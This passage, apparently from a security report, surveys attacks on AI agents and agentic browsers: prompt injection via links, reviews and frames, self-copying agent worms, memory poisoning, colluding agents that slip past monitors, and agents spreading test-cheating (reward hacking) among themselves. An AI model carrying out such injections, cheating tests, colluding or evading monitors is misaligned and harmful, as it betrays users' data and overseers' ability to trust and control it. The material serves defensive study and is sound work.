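SAGA's token shows that the travel agent may contact the calendar agent. It contains nothing about the employee's request, so the calendar agent can't use it to distinguish a question about her free days from one about her clients. A more detailed token would help, but, as with WebAgents, an injected instruction could still lead the travel agent to misuse whatever the token allows, for example by choosing a flight with two connections.

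The user's wishes can also change while a token stays valid. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, somebody at the company corrects the limit in its system to $10,000, the amount it should have been from the start. The agent checked its limit only at the beginning, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The supplier has acted in good faith, and the company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

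Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this. Tokens that expire quickly help in the same way, because an agent has to keep asking for new ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. This gives people time to catch a mistake, but it would be little use for a fare that sells out in ten minutes.

### Who may create an agent?

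An attacker may be able to create an agent in somebody else's name instead of tricking an existing one. In July 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw that allowed this in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees can build for use inside their company. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), a ChatGPT link could carry instructions straight into the tool for building agents. When an employee clicked the link, the tool built an agent without asking her to confirm anything. It connected the agent to the email, calendar and files she had already linked to ChatGPT, turned off requests for approval, published the agent and scheduled it to receive further instructions from the attacker.

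A tampered ChatGPT link could create an AI agent that would keep taking orders every five minutes, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. Zenity regards the attack as a descendant of cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes someone's browser send a request they never intended. The older attack usually produces one unwanted action, such as a bank transfer, but this one produced an agent that could keep acting. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions.

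Intersecting permissions would not have stopped this attack, because the agent had the employee's own authority and no more. She had not decided to create the agent, and a confirmation screen that a link can't skip would have required her to make that decision.

The attacker could also turn off the approvals meant to protect the employee. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says actions that change data need a person's approval by default, but an agent's author can change this setting, and the attacker was in effect the author. Administrators can limit who may build and publish agents, which would reduce the number of people an attacker could usefully target with such a link. Requiring an administrator's consent to remove approvals would be safer still.

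Agents can also create other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a version of the confused deputy problem in which an agent that lacks a permission launches another agent that has it. A fabric can prevent this by giving a new agent no more authority than its creator has. SAGA is stricter and lets only verified people register agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy has the same keys as the original and so gains no new authority.

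Somebody must also be able to stop these agents. If an administrator shuts down an agent that has started five others, the five may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down every agent below it, and that each agent should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails to arrive.

### What approval can catch

Supervised mode would have given Costello's administrator a chance to refuse. The administrator would have seen requests to read one ticket and update another, both routine at a help desk. To spot the attack, the administrator would have had to ask why sorting a ticket involved a second one. This would have been much easier if the request had shown the original task next to the proposed change, along with the private text about to be copied.

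People also stop reading requests when there are too many. If ten agents each ask for approval twelve times an hour, their supervisor gets a request every 30 seconds on average. Reid and colleagues cite research showing that people come to over-trust automated systems, and they warn that repeated requests can turn approval into a reflex. They don't measure how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents.

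The proposed remedy is to treat reviewers' attention as limited. A company would set a maximum number of reviews per person and pause less important agents when the queue got too long. Software would decide on small, reversible actions, and a person would review those that are expensive or hard to undo. The company would also plant known bad requests and count how many the reviewers catch. This is probably the most valuable measure, because without it the company can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

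One well-designed approval is enough for the flight. The travel agent can search fares freely, then show the employee the exact flight, date, passenger and price. If her runtime signs those details when she agrees, the airline can refuse any booking that differs from them. The signed details are much better evidence of what she wanted than a general permission to buy tickets. That evidence still depends on her noticing the two connections, and on the runtime displaying the same details that it signs.

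### Tracing an action across companies

When something goes wrong, an investigator has to establish which agent caused it and on whose authority that agent acted. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems. In the ServiceNow case, a log that recorded only the account in use would have pointed to the administrator, since the agents were using the administrator's rights. The log would also need to record the ticket that the first agent read and the request that agent sent to the second.

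Reid and colleagues point out that harm can come from many steps that were each reasonable. When that happens, better records won't reveal a decisive mistake. They recommend deciding beforehand who answers for what, for example by naming an owner for each system, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding such a mistake.

Within one company, good logs and a separate identity for every running copy of an agent mostly solve these problems. When agents work across companies, each company's log covers only its own systems. Suppose the employee approved a flight on Thursday and received a ticket for Friday. Her runtime has a record of the approval and the airline has a record of the booking, but neither record shows what happened on the other side. Her employer's fabric has a third record, which lists the free days that the calendar agent supplied.

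Reid and colleagues propose that companies each sign their own part of the record, link the parts through a shared identity system, and use a shared log that would expose any later changes. If the airline can produce a request for Friday signed by the travel agent, the mistake happened before the request reached the airline. If the signed request was for Thursday, the airline made the mistake. A company's signature on its own log is weaker evidence. It proves that the company committed to an account of events and can't quietly change it afterwards, but not that the events happened.

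Disputes can arise even when the records are complete. In another of their examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs would contain the same message. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on definitions in advance, or by having each agent restate the terms in full before the deal becomes binding.

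Card payments already have part of this system. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. This helps establish who acted, but it doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing.

All of this works best where companies have agreed to common rules, including what evidence counts and who settles disputes. A card network or marketplace can require participants to follow such rules. Nobody can do that on the open web, where Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any agent they meet may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Following this advice, the employee's company would limit how much the travel agent can commit the company to without a person's approval.

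## What can one agent's messages do to the others?

A message can do harm even if it really comes from the agent that signed it. If instructions hidden in a hotel review lead the travel agent to send the calendar agent a request, the signature is valid, but a stranger determined the request's content.

The calendar agent may not notice, because its model reads other agents' messages, like web pages, in the same stream as its owner's instructions. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in OpenClaw, the agent program that WebAgents runs on.

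Labelling each message with its source gives limited protection on its own, because the label is only more text in the model's input. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, marked every agent's messages so that the next agent could tell them apart from the user's. The marks did not stop attacks by themselves but worked well when combined with other defences.

### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

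The simplest mechanism is relayed injection, in which text from outside causes one agent to instruct another. The ServiceNow help-desk ticket worked this way. Relayed injection lets an attacker reach an agent that never reads anything from outside the company, but the instruction tends to stop there because nothing in it makes the second agent pass it on.

Attackers can get around this by adding an instruction for each agent to copy the text onward. In one 2024 study, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Morris II moved between simulated email assistants. In another, Lee and Tiwari sent malicious text down chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, instructions that weren't self-copying often failed to get past the second agent, and only self-copying text reliably went further.

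Copying the malicious instructions from agent to agent mattered less when every agent could read the whole conversation. Instructions without the copying step were even slightly better at stealing data through longer chains of agents, probably because copying gave the agents one more thing to get wrong. GPT-4o recognised attacks better than GPT-3.5 did, but when it was fooled, it carried them out more accurately.

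Those models are obsolete, and researchers have since tested newer ones in more realistic systems. Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a closed network. Their worm survived restarts by getting into a file that OpenClaw loads as instructions at the start of every session. It then spread to other agents through shared chats. It succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models. The most successful route was a malicious skill that one agent recommended to another, which worked 82 per cent of the time. Text that agents passed on directly tended to lose its exact wording, and the longest chains had five steps.

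OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do to the computer, stopped the worm completely. But the controls needed to break the cycle were not switched on in any of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread among agents through ordinary conversation. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a cause and had it message the others. In one run, a love of whales spread through a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents began writing software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas spread less well. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

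A model that resists one kind of message may still comply with another. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, and each new agent received a request to perform an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source, and to pass the request on. Here GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 refused completely and warned the other agent.

### Poisoned memory

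An attacker can also harm agents without messaging them, by getting text into a memory they use. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with what an agent has stored. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes a similar risk in the databases that agents consult. A false entry can lead one agent to a bad decision, and the error can then pass through a chain of services that trust one another.

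A false entry in the fabric's shared memory can mislead other agents even if it contains no instruction. Suppose somebody adds a note saying that a client's office has moved across town. The calendar agent would allow the wrong travel time and the travel agent would book the wrong hotel. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss the note.

For the attack to work, an agent has to store the text and later retrieve it at the right moment. In the paired experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped each agent's conversation between meetings, so the message could survive only in files. Agents that had saved it in the file that OpenClaw loads as instructions passed it on successfully 55 per cent of the time. Those that had saved it elsewhere succeeded 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up.

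Lee and Tiwari had found something similar in a simulated town, where a model rated the importance of each memory and the rating partly determined which memories agents recalled. Malicious text spread when it also manipulated its own rating; otherwise, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero. Preventing agents from rewriting their own startup instructions would therefore remove much of the danger, even if they could still save anything in ordinary notes.

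### Persuasion over several messages

An attacker who can hold a conversation can spread a request over several messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues published an exchange in which an affected agent told a newly started one about a curious file it kept finding that advertised a cryptocurrency, and offered to share the instructions behind it. The new agent was interested but said it would refuse anything deceptive. When it saw the full text, it pointed out the pressure tactics, then copied the text into its own startup file anyway.

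One conversation can't show whether a single message would have failed. The researchers let agents talk for ten turns or more but did not study very long sessions. Earlier work on debates between agents, cited in *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that a hostile participant could make the others more likely to break their safety rules over repeated rounds. Gradual steering is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for self-copying text.

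Sellers have a commercial reason to persuade buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Buyers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked sellers' agents about prices and services, and paid for the offer they chose. All the customers and businesses were fictional.

The researchers then put manipulative text in some sellers' descriptions and compared the results with honest descriptions. They tried five tactics:

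- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and popularity
- frightening claims about competitors
- a basic prompt injection telling agents to choose this seller
- a stronger injection that presented the competitors as an emergency

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of the manipulation attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. Prompt injection often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two small models also paid more to sellers with fake awards or reviews. Because the manipulation was in the descriptions, the experiment did not test a seller's agent that adapts its pitch to the buyer's replies.

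A seller could gain even more by answering quickly. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Most models almost never chose the third offer, and even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most evenly, chose it only 13 per cent of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the lies well, took the first offer every time in some conditions. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If the travel agent has the same bias, an airline with a mediocre fare could win the employee's booking by replying first, and no security check would detect a problem.

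A buyer's software could counter this by collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them to the model together. Finding more sellers may not help. When the researchers increased the search results from 3 to 100, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

### How far can a message spread?

Whether a self-copying message dies out or takes over depends mainly on how many agents each affected agent reaches and what share of them accept it:

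growth per generation = agents reached × share that accept

Suppose each affected agent reaches 5 others. If 30 per cent accept, the growth is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, so one affected agent leads to an average of 1.5 more in the first generation, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. If only 15 per cent accept, the growth is 0.75, so each generation is a quarter smaller than the last. The outbreak then ends after affecting an average of four agents, including the first.

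With five contacts per agent, the turning point is an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, at which each affected agent affects one other on average. A company can bring that average below one by making agents harder to convince or by limiting whom they can contact. At 30 per cent acceptance, cutting the contacts from five to three lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.9.

Papadopoulos and colleagues use the same reasoning. At the 55 per cent rate they measured for messages in the startup file, two contacts per agent would be enough for the spread to grow. But they had chosen the messages for their ability to spread and tested them mainly on two fairly susceptible models.

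This simple model ignores luck, among other things. Even at 30 per cent acceptance, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that the first agent convinces nobody. It also assumes an endless supply of new agents. In Lee and Tiwari's towns of 10 to 50 agents, the spread started fast and slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained.

How far an idea spreads also depends on which agents can contact each other. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first agent contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, few agents adopted the idea. A company could therefore place an agent that is hard to fool between its public-facing agents and the others. That agent would also be a bottleneck, and if it were fooled, it could reach every agent behind it.

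Messages also change as agents reword them. One message began as a demand for AI rights and became a vague promise to treat the next agent kindly. It was still spreading but had lost most of its original content. Attackers can prevent such changes by telling agents to copy the message exactly, but this also makes it easier to recognise.

Agents differ in how readily they accept a message, and the same agent may react differently in another setting. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on, and agents told that they were on social media were more suspicious. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the discussion forum for bots, the researchers could not get any message to spread by text alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none that spread very successfully.

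Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's startup instructions worked best. It made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to beat it. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to delete the message, an effect that the simple model also leaves out. The warning is so easy to add that every fabric should probably include one, but it would not help against a false address in shared memory, which doesn't tell agents to pass it on.

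Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. When a team of agents shares one computer, an attacker who controls one of them may already have access to everything the others could provide. But in an agent fabric, if the agent that approves payments accepts messages only from other internal agents, an attacker outside the company may only be able to reach it through one of them.

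### Can one defence cover every attack?

Researchers usually test a defence against one attack in a system they built themselves, which makes results hard to compare. ORBIT, which Hagag and colleagues released in September 2026, is a shared test system that covers web browsing, programming, desktop work, customer service and the sharing of limited resources. Researchers can connect the agents in a chain, in a star where one agent hands out work to the rest, in a mesh where they all talk to each other, or in other arrangements.

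ORBIT supports four kinds of attack: harmful requests from the user, prompt injection, an agent that secretly works for an attacker, and collusion between agents. The main comparisons cover all of these except prompt injection. They test four defences:

- a security prompt, which adds warnings to the agents' instructions
- a monitor, a second model that judges each action separately
- a guardian, which judges each action but also remembers earlier ones
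- a dual-model design, in which one model reads untrusted material and gives the other only a summary

The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the agents worked in a star.

| Defence | Harmful requests, browsing | Harmful requests, writing malware | One compromised agent, programming | Colluding agents, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Security prompt | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
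| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian worked well against a single compromised agent but had no measurable effect on collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless when judged separately. The other differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. A security prompt was the best defence against harmful browsing requests but did little against a compromised agent, so a company that tested only one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong defence.

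Collusion doesn't always benefit the agents that collude. In a test where agents assigned software tasks, the colluding agents gained no more than their fair share, even with no defence in place.

The defences also had different drawbacks. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 per cent of harmless programming tasks, but the agents usually found another way, and their performance did not measurably change. Making the monitor less strict removed these mistakes but let the compromised agent succeed 30 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent. The dual-model design cut the agents' success rate on programming problems by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful detail.

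The arrangement of the agents also mattered. Qwen3-235B carried out 17 per cent of harmful browsing requests when it worked alone and 36 per cent in a star arrangement, perhaps because splitting up a request makes each part look more innocent. The choice of model mattered even more. Without a defence, the rate for agents working alone ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27 per cent for Llama 70B.

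ORBIT uses fixed attacks, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they would against an attacker who adapts. Each column in the table uses the model most vulnerable to that column's attack, so the columns cannot be compared.

### Cheating that spreads by itself

Messages can spread bad behaviour even if nobody intends harm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

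When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work and told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Further tests showed that most of this increase came from telling agents what the system would accept. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

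In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the rejected code in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Removing it from the record might work better than only rejecting it, but Vaid has not tested this.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the record did not show that the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the system had accepted it. A warning left as a note in the record had almost no effect.

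Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't show whether work had passed. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12 per cent.

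Cheating spread somewhat further when the connections were random than when neighbours were also neighbours of each other (34 per cent against 26). This is expected, since agents in a tight cluster keep showing the cheat to others who have already seen it, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

The habit of cheating lasted only in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new session between tasks therefore seems a simple precaution.

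Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In other research that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether a company's travel agents, for example, would learn from one another to split a booking into two payments to get around a spending limit.

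### When no agent checks the whole job

Agents can also fail as a group when each does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said it should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

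Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

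The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the same differences consistently accounted for part of that gap with only one of the five models.

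Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. It did help to appoint a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any agent's work, or to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. The safety lead got teams to test and repair the finished software. The written requirements didn't change how often teams did this, but they seem to have made each agent more cautious. Each remedy had uneven results on its own, and using both was the most reliable choice. The combination made teams nearly as safe as an agent working alone in almost every case, although a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

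The travel example has the same weakness. All three agents could do their jobs correctly and still leave the employee with a flight that lands after her meeting starts. Her employer could have one agent check the whole trip before she pays.

A safety lead would have less power here than in the experiments, where every agent worked for the same team. The employer can't authorize its agent to rewrite the airline's work, so the lead could only refuse the booking or ask for a different one. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, but a marketplace would mix agents from many companies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no framework requires AI laboratories to test how their agents behave together, or gives them a way to do it.

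## Why does the browser's separation of websites not separate agents?

While planning her trip, the employee may have her calendar, webmail and the airline's site open in the same browser. The same-origin policy stops these sites from reading one another's data, but an agent that works in all the tabs on her behalf can still read data from each of them, because the browser treats the agent more like a user than a website.

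### What the browser keeps apart

The browser compares whole origins, so an airline's booking pages and payment pages count as two origins if they have different host names. The policy also covers frames, the boxes in which one page displays another. When a news site shows an advertisement in a frame, neither page can read the other's contents.

Chrome reinforces this with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes. If an attacker takes over the process displaying a malicious page, the bank's page is not in that process's memory.

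Both protections control pages and their scripts, but not the user, who can read a date in one tab and type it into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* makes the same distinction between automatic transfers, which the policy exists to stop, and copying by hand, which is the user's own decision.

An agent can copy text between sites automatically. It reads one page with the browser's own functions, keeps the text in its conversation history, and types some of it into the next page. No script from one site requests data from the other, so the same-origin policy does not block the transfer.

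For the same paper, researchers measured how often this goes wrong. They built imitation websites and had an agent handle private data on one of them, such as a bank or a calendar. They then gave it an ordinary job, such as replying to a comment, on a second site where they had planted instructions to reveal the data. When using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Perplexity's AI browser Comet wrote exactly the data they wanted into the second site in 92 of 150 runs (61 per cent). OpenAI's Atlas did so in 99 of 150 (66 per cent).

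In tests without planted instructions, no data leaked when an agent visited one site after the other. In another of these tests, a page displayed the private site in a frame, and the agent was asked to summarise the whole page in a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, copied the private data into the outer page every time. A user who gives that instruction may not realise that part of the page comes from another site.

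### How small violations combine into a leak

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, offers a general model of these failures that divides an agent-hosting browser into four trust zones. The chat context holds the agent's conversation and local state. Third-party servers, usually the model supplier's, receive whatever the agent sends to the model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including attackers' sites and documents.

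Every tool the agent uses moves data between zones, and the model names four kinds of violation:

- Injection brings untrusted material into the chat, as when the travel agent reads a hotel review that contains instructions.
- "Context in" brings private data from a website into the chat, as when the agent opens the employee's calendar. The data then usually goes on to the model supplier too.
- "Reverse context in" uses the chat to change something on the user's side, such as which account she is signed in to or what is in her browsing history.
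- "Context out" sends data from the chat to the outside, for example in the address of a page that the agent opens.

Injection alone can make an agent give false answers. Trail of Bits used a planted document to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Combining injection with "context out" leaks the conversation. If the attacker also adds "context in", the agent first fetches data from a site where the user has an account. The leak then includes the user's private data, because the agent's requests automatically carry the user's cookies.

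Another combination, injection plus "reverse context in", made an agent silently sign the user in to the attacker's account. If the user then entered her passport number, thinking the account was hers, the attacker could read it.

Restricting an agent to approved sites did not reliably prevent leaks, because even a search query can carry data. The researchers did not name the browsers they tested, since the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Their study explains how the attacks work but gives no success rates.

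### A rule that counts websites

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents as a long-term remedy. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it may contact only that origin. With two or more, it may send no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced what the model does next. Each attached file counts as an origin. A web search counts as several because its results come from many sites, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

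The employee asked for a flight that fits around her meetings. If the agent reads her calendar first, it can't contact the airline, and if it starts with a web search, it can't open any of the results. The results for other travel tasks are below.

| Task | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Compare three pages that she has opened and attached to the chat | Allowed, because the agent doesn't need to send any requests |
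| Find and buy a fare on one airline's site | Allowed only if every page, including payment, has the same origin |
| Check two airlines and book the cheaper one | Forbidden |
| Find a flight around her calendar | Forbidden |
| Copy a flight from an attached itinerary into her calendar | Forbidden |

She could get around this by looking up her free days and typing them into the chat, since text she types herself adds no origin. But then she would be doing the copying she wanted the agent to do.

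The rule would also block transfers that carry no risk. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* points out that an agent may read one site and later do a job entirely within another. Labelling everything in the conversation with every origin the agent has read makes the second job look like a leak. Labels on individual pieces of data are more precise, but they require working out which earlier data each new sentence came from.

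The rule also would not stop an attack within one site. The Trail of Bits researchers sent a malicious Instagram message that led an agent to reveal the user's contacts. Both the message and the contacts were on Instagram, and the agent could have used Instagram's chat to send the contacts to the attacker. Likewise, a review on the airline's site could get the travel agent to book the wrong flight there.

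The rule makes most sense as a default for risky situations, such as when the agent has just read a page written by a stranger. Applying it to all work would remove most of the reasons for having a browser agent.

### How far seven browsers let agents reach

Browser makers have not settled on a common rule. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 with pairs of harmless websites they had made. The main results follow, and those for Atlas are from Agent Mode, the setting in which it could act on pages.

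| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeyed instructions on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
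| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the last column means little, because the researchers only asked each agent to do what the page instructed and didn't attempt a sophisticated attack. The other columns are more informative, because a browser that never passes frames to its model can't leak them, even if the model follows malicious instructions. Firefox AI Mode, for example, which was the safest and least useful of the seven, gave its model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user had clicked a button to summarise it.

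All seven agents saw pages as the signed-in user sees them. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every site, could run its own scripts inside pages, including in frames from other sites.

The researchers carried out a full theft only on Atlas. A malicious page got the agent to copy text from a frame belonging to another site and submit it. They also got a malicious frame to steal from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because sites that hold secrets often refuse to appear in other sites' frames, but many of them display advertisements. OpenAI has since closed Atlas. Chrome, Claude and Comet gave their agents the access the attack needs, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them.

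Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Even that resistance would not stop a site from planting false information without giving the agent any instruction. Near the end of the tests, they asked Comet which animals a fictional person called Alice liked, and it combined answers from several of their sites and past conversations. A fake banking site could plant a false telephone number in the same way, and the agent might supply it weeks later when the user asked how to reach her bank.

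The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, said that by July Perplexity had also declined it and Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, helped fund the research through gifts.

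The problem continued after those versions. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. An email, a calendar invitation or a link was enough to make five AI browsers, including those from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, act against their users.

### Chrome's defences

Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, limits an agent to the websites its task requires. For each session, the browser keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame whose origin is on neither list, Chrome removes the frame before passing the page to the model.

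In the travel example, the agent could have read-only access to her calendar and read-write access to the airline's site. Her webmail would be on neither list, so a compromised agent couldn't open it. Unlike the Trail of Bits rule, this arrangement lets the agent finish the job by using the calendar and the airline's site together.

A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal and makes the agent plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

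Chrome also prompts the user to confirm certain steps. Some of these protections are fixed rules that apply regardless of the model's output, while others depend on a model's judgement.

| Protection | Fixed rule or model judgement |
|---|---|
| Keeping the agent to the listed origins | Fixed rule |
| Deciding whether a new origin is relevant to the task | Model judgement, by a variant of the Critic |
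| Refusing web addresses that the model composed, unless they are known and public | Fixed rule |
| Deciding whether an action serves the user's goal | Model judgement, by the Critic |
| Asking before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites | Fixed rule, using a list of sites |
| Asking before a purchase, a payment or a message | Largely model judgement, since the agent has to recognise the step |
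| Detecting prompt injection in a page | Model judgement, by a classifier |

The lists therefore strictly limit which sites the agent can use, but a model chooses those sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome determines which sites are relevant and how well this process withstands malicious input. The Critic doesn't read the web, but the agent that proposes new sites does, so an attacker can at least influence the proposals. If text on a page made the agent ask to open her webmail "to find the booking reference", the Critic might well approve the request.

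The lists also can't prevent misuse between two sites that both belong to the task. The agent needs to read the employee's free days from her calendar and type into the airline's form. If text on the airline's site led the agent to type her client's name from the calendar into that form as well, the data would move from a readable origin to a writable one, which the design permits. It would again be up to the Critic, the classifier or the employee to stop this.

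*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* reports tests of five classifiers of this kind, none of them Google's. All five either missed many attacks or raised many false alarms. WARD missed at most 2 per cent of pages with planted instructions but flagged between 26 and 47 per cent of clean pages, depending on the website. BrowseSafe missed between 41 and 64 per cent of pages with planted instructions.

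According to Parker, the first version of Google's design tracked only the read-writable list, so it did not separately limit what the agent could read. That may be why Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites in the Washington tests two months later. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome restricts its agent to relevant sites, but did not mention a separate list for reading. For companies, Chrome now also applies an employee's access rules to her agents. This keeps an agent out of records she can't open, but it doesn't separate the many sites she can open from one another.

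Google tests Chrome continually with automated attacks and measures how many succeed, but neither Parker nor Berschadski published the results, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Google has still documented far more than some competitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet ran without approval steps once the user had started it. It also found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no testing by outsiders.

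### Checking web requests instead of clicks

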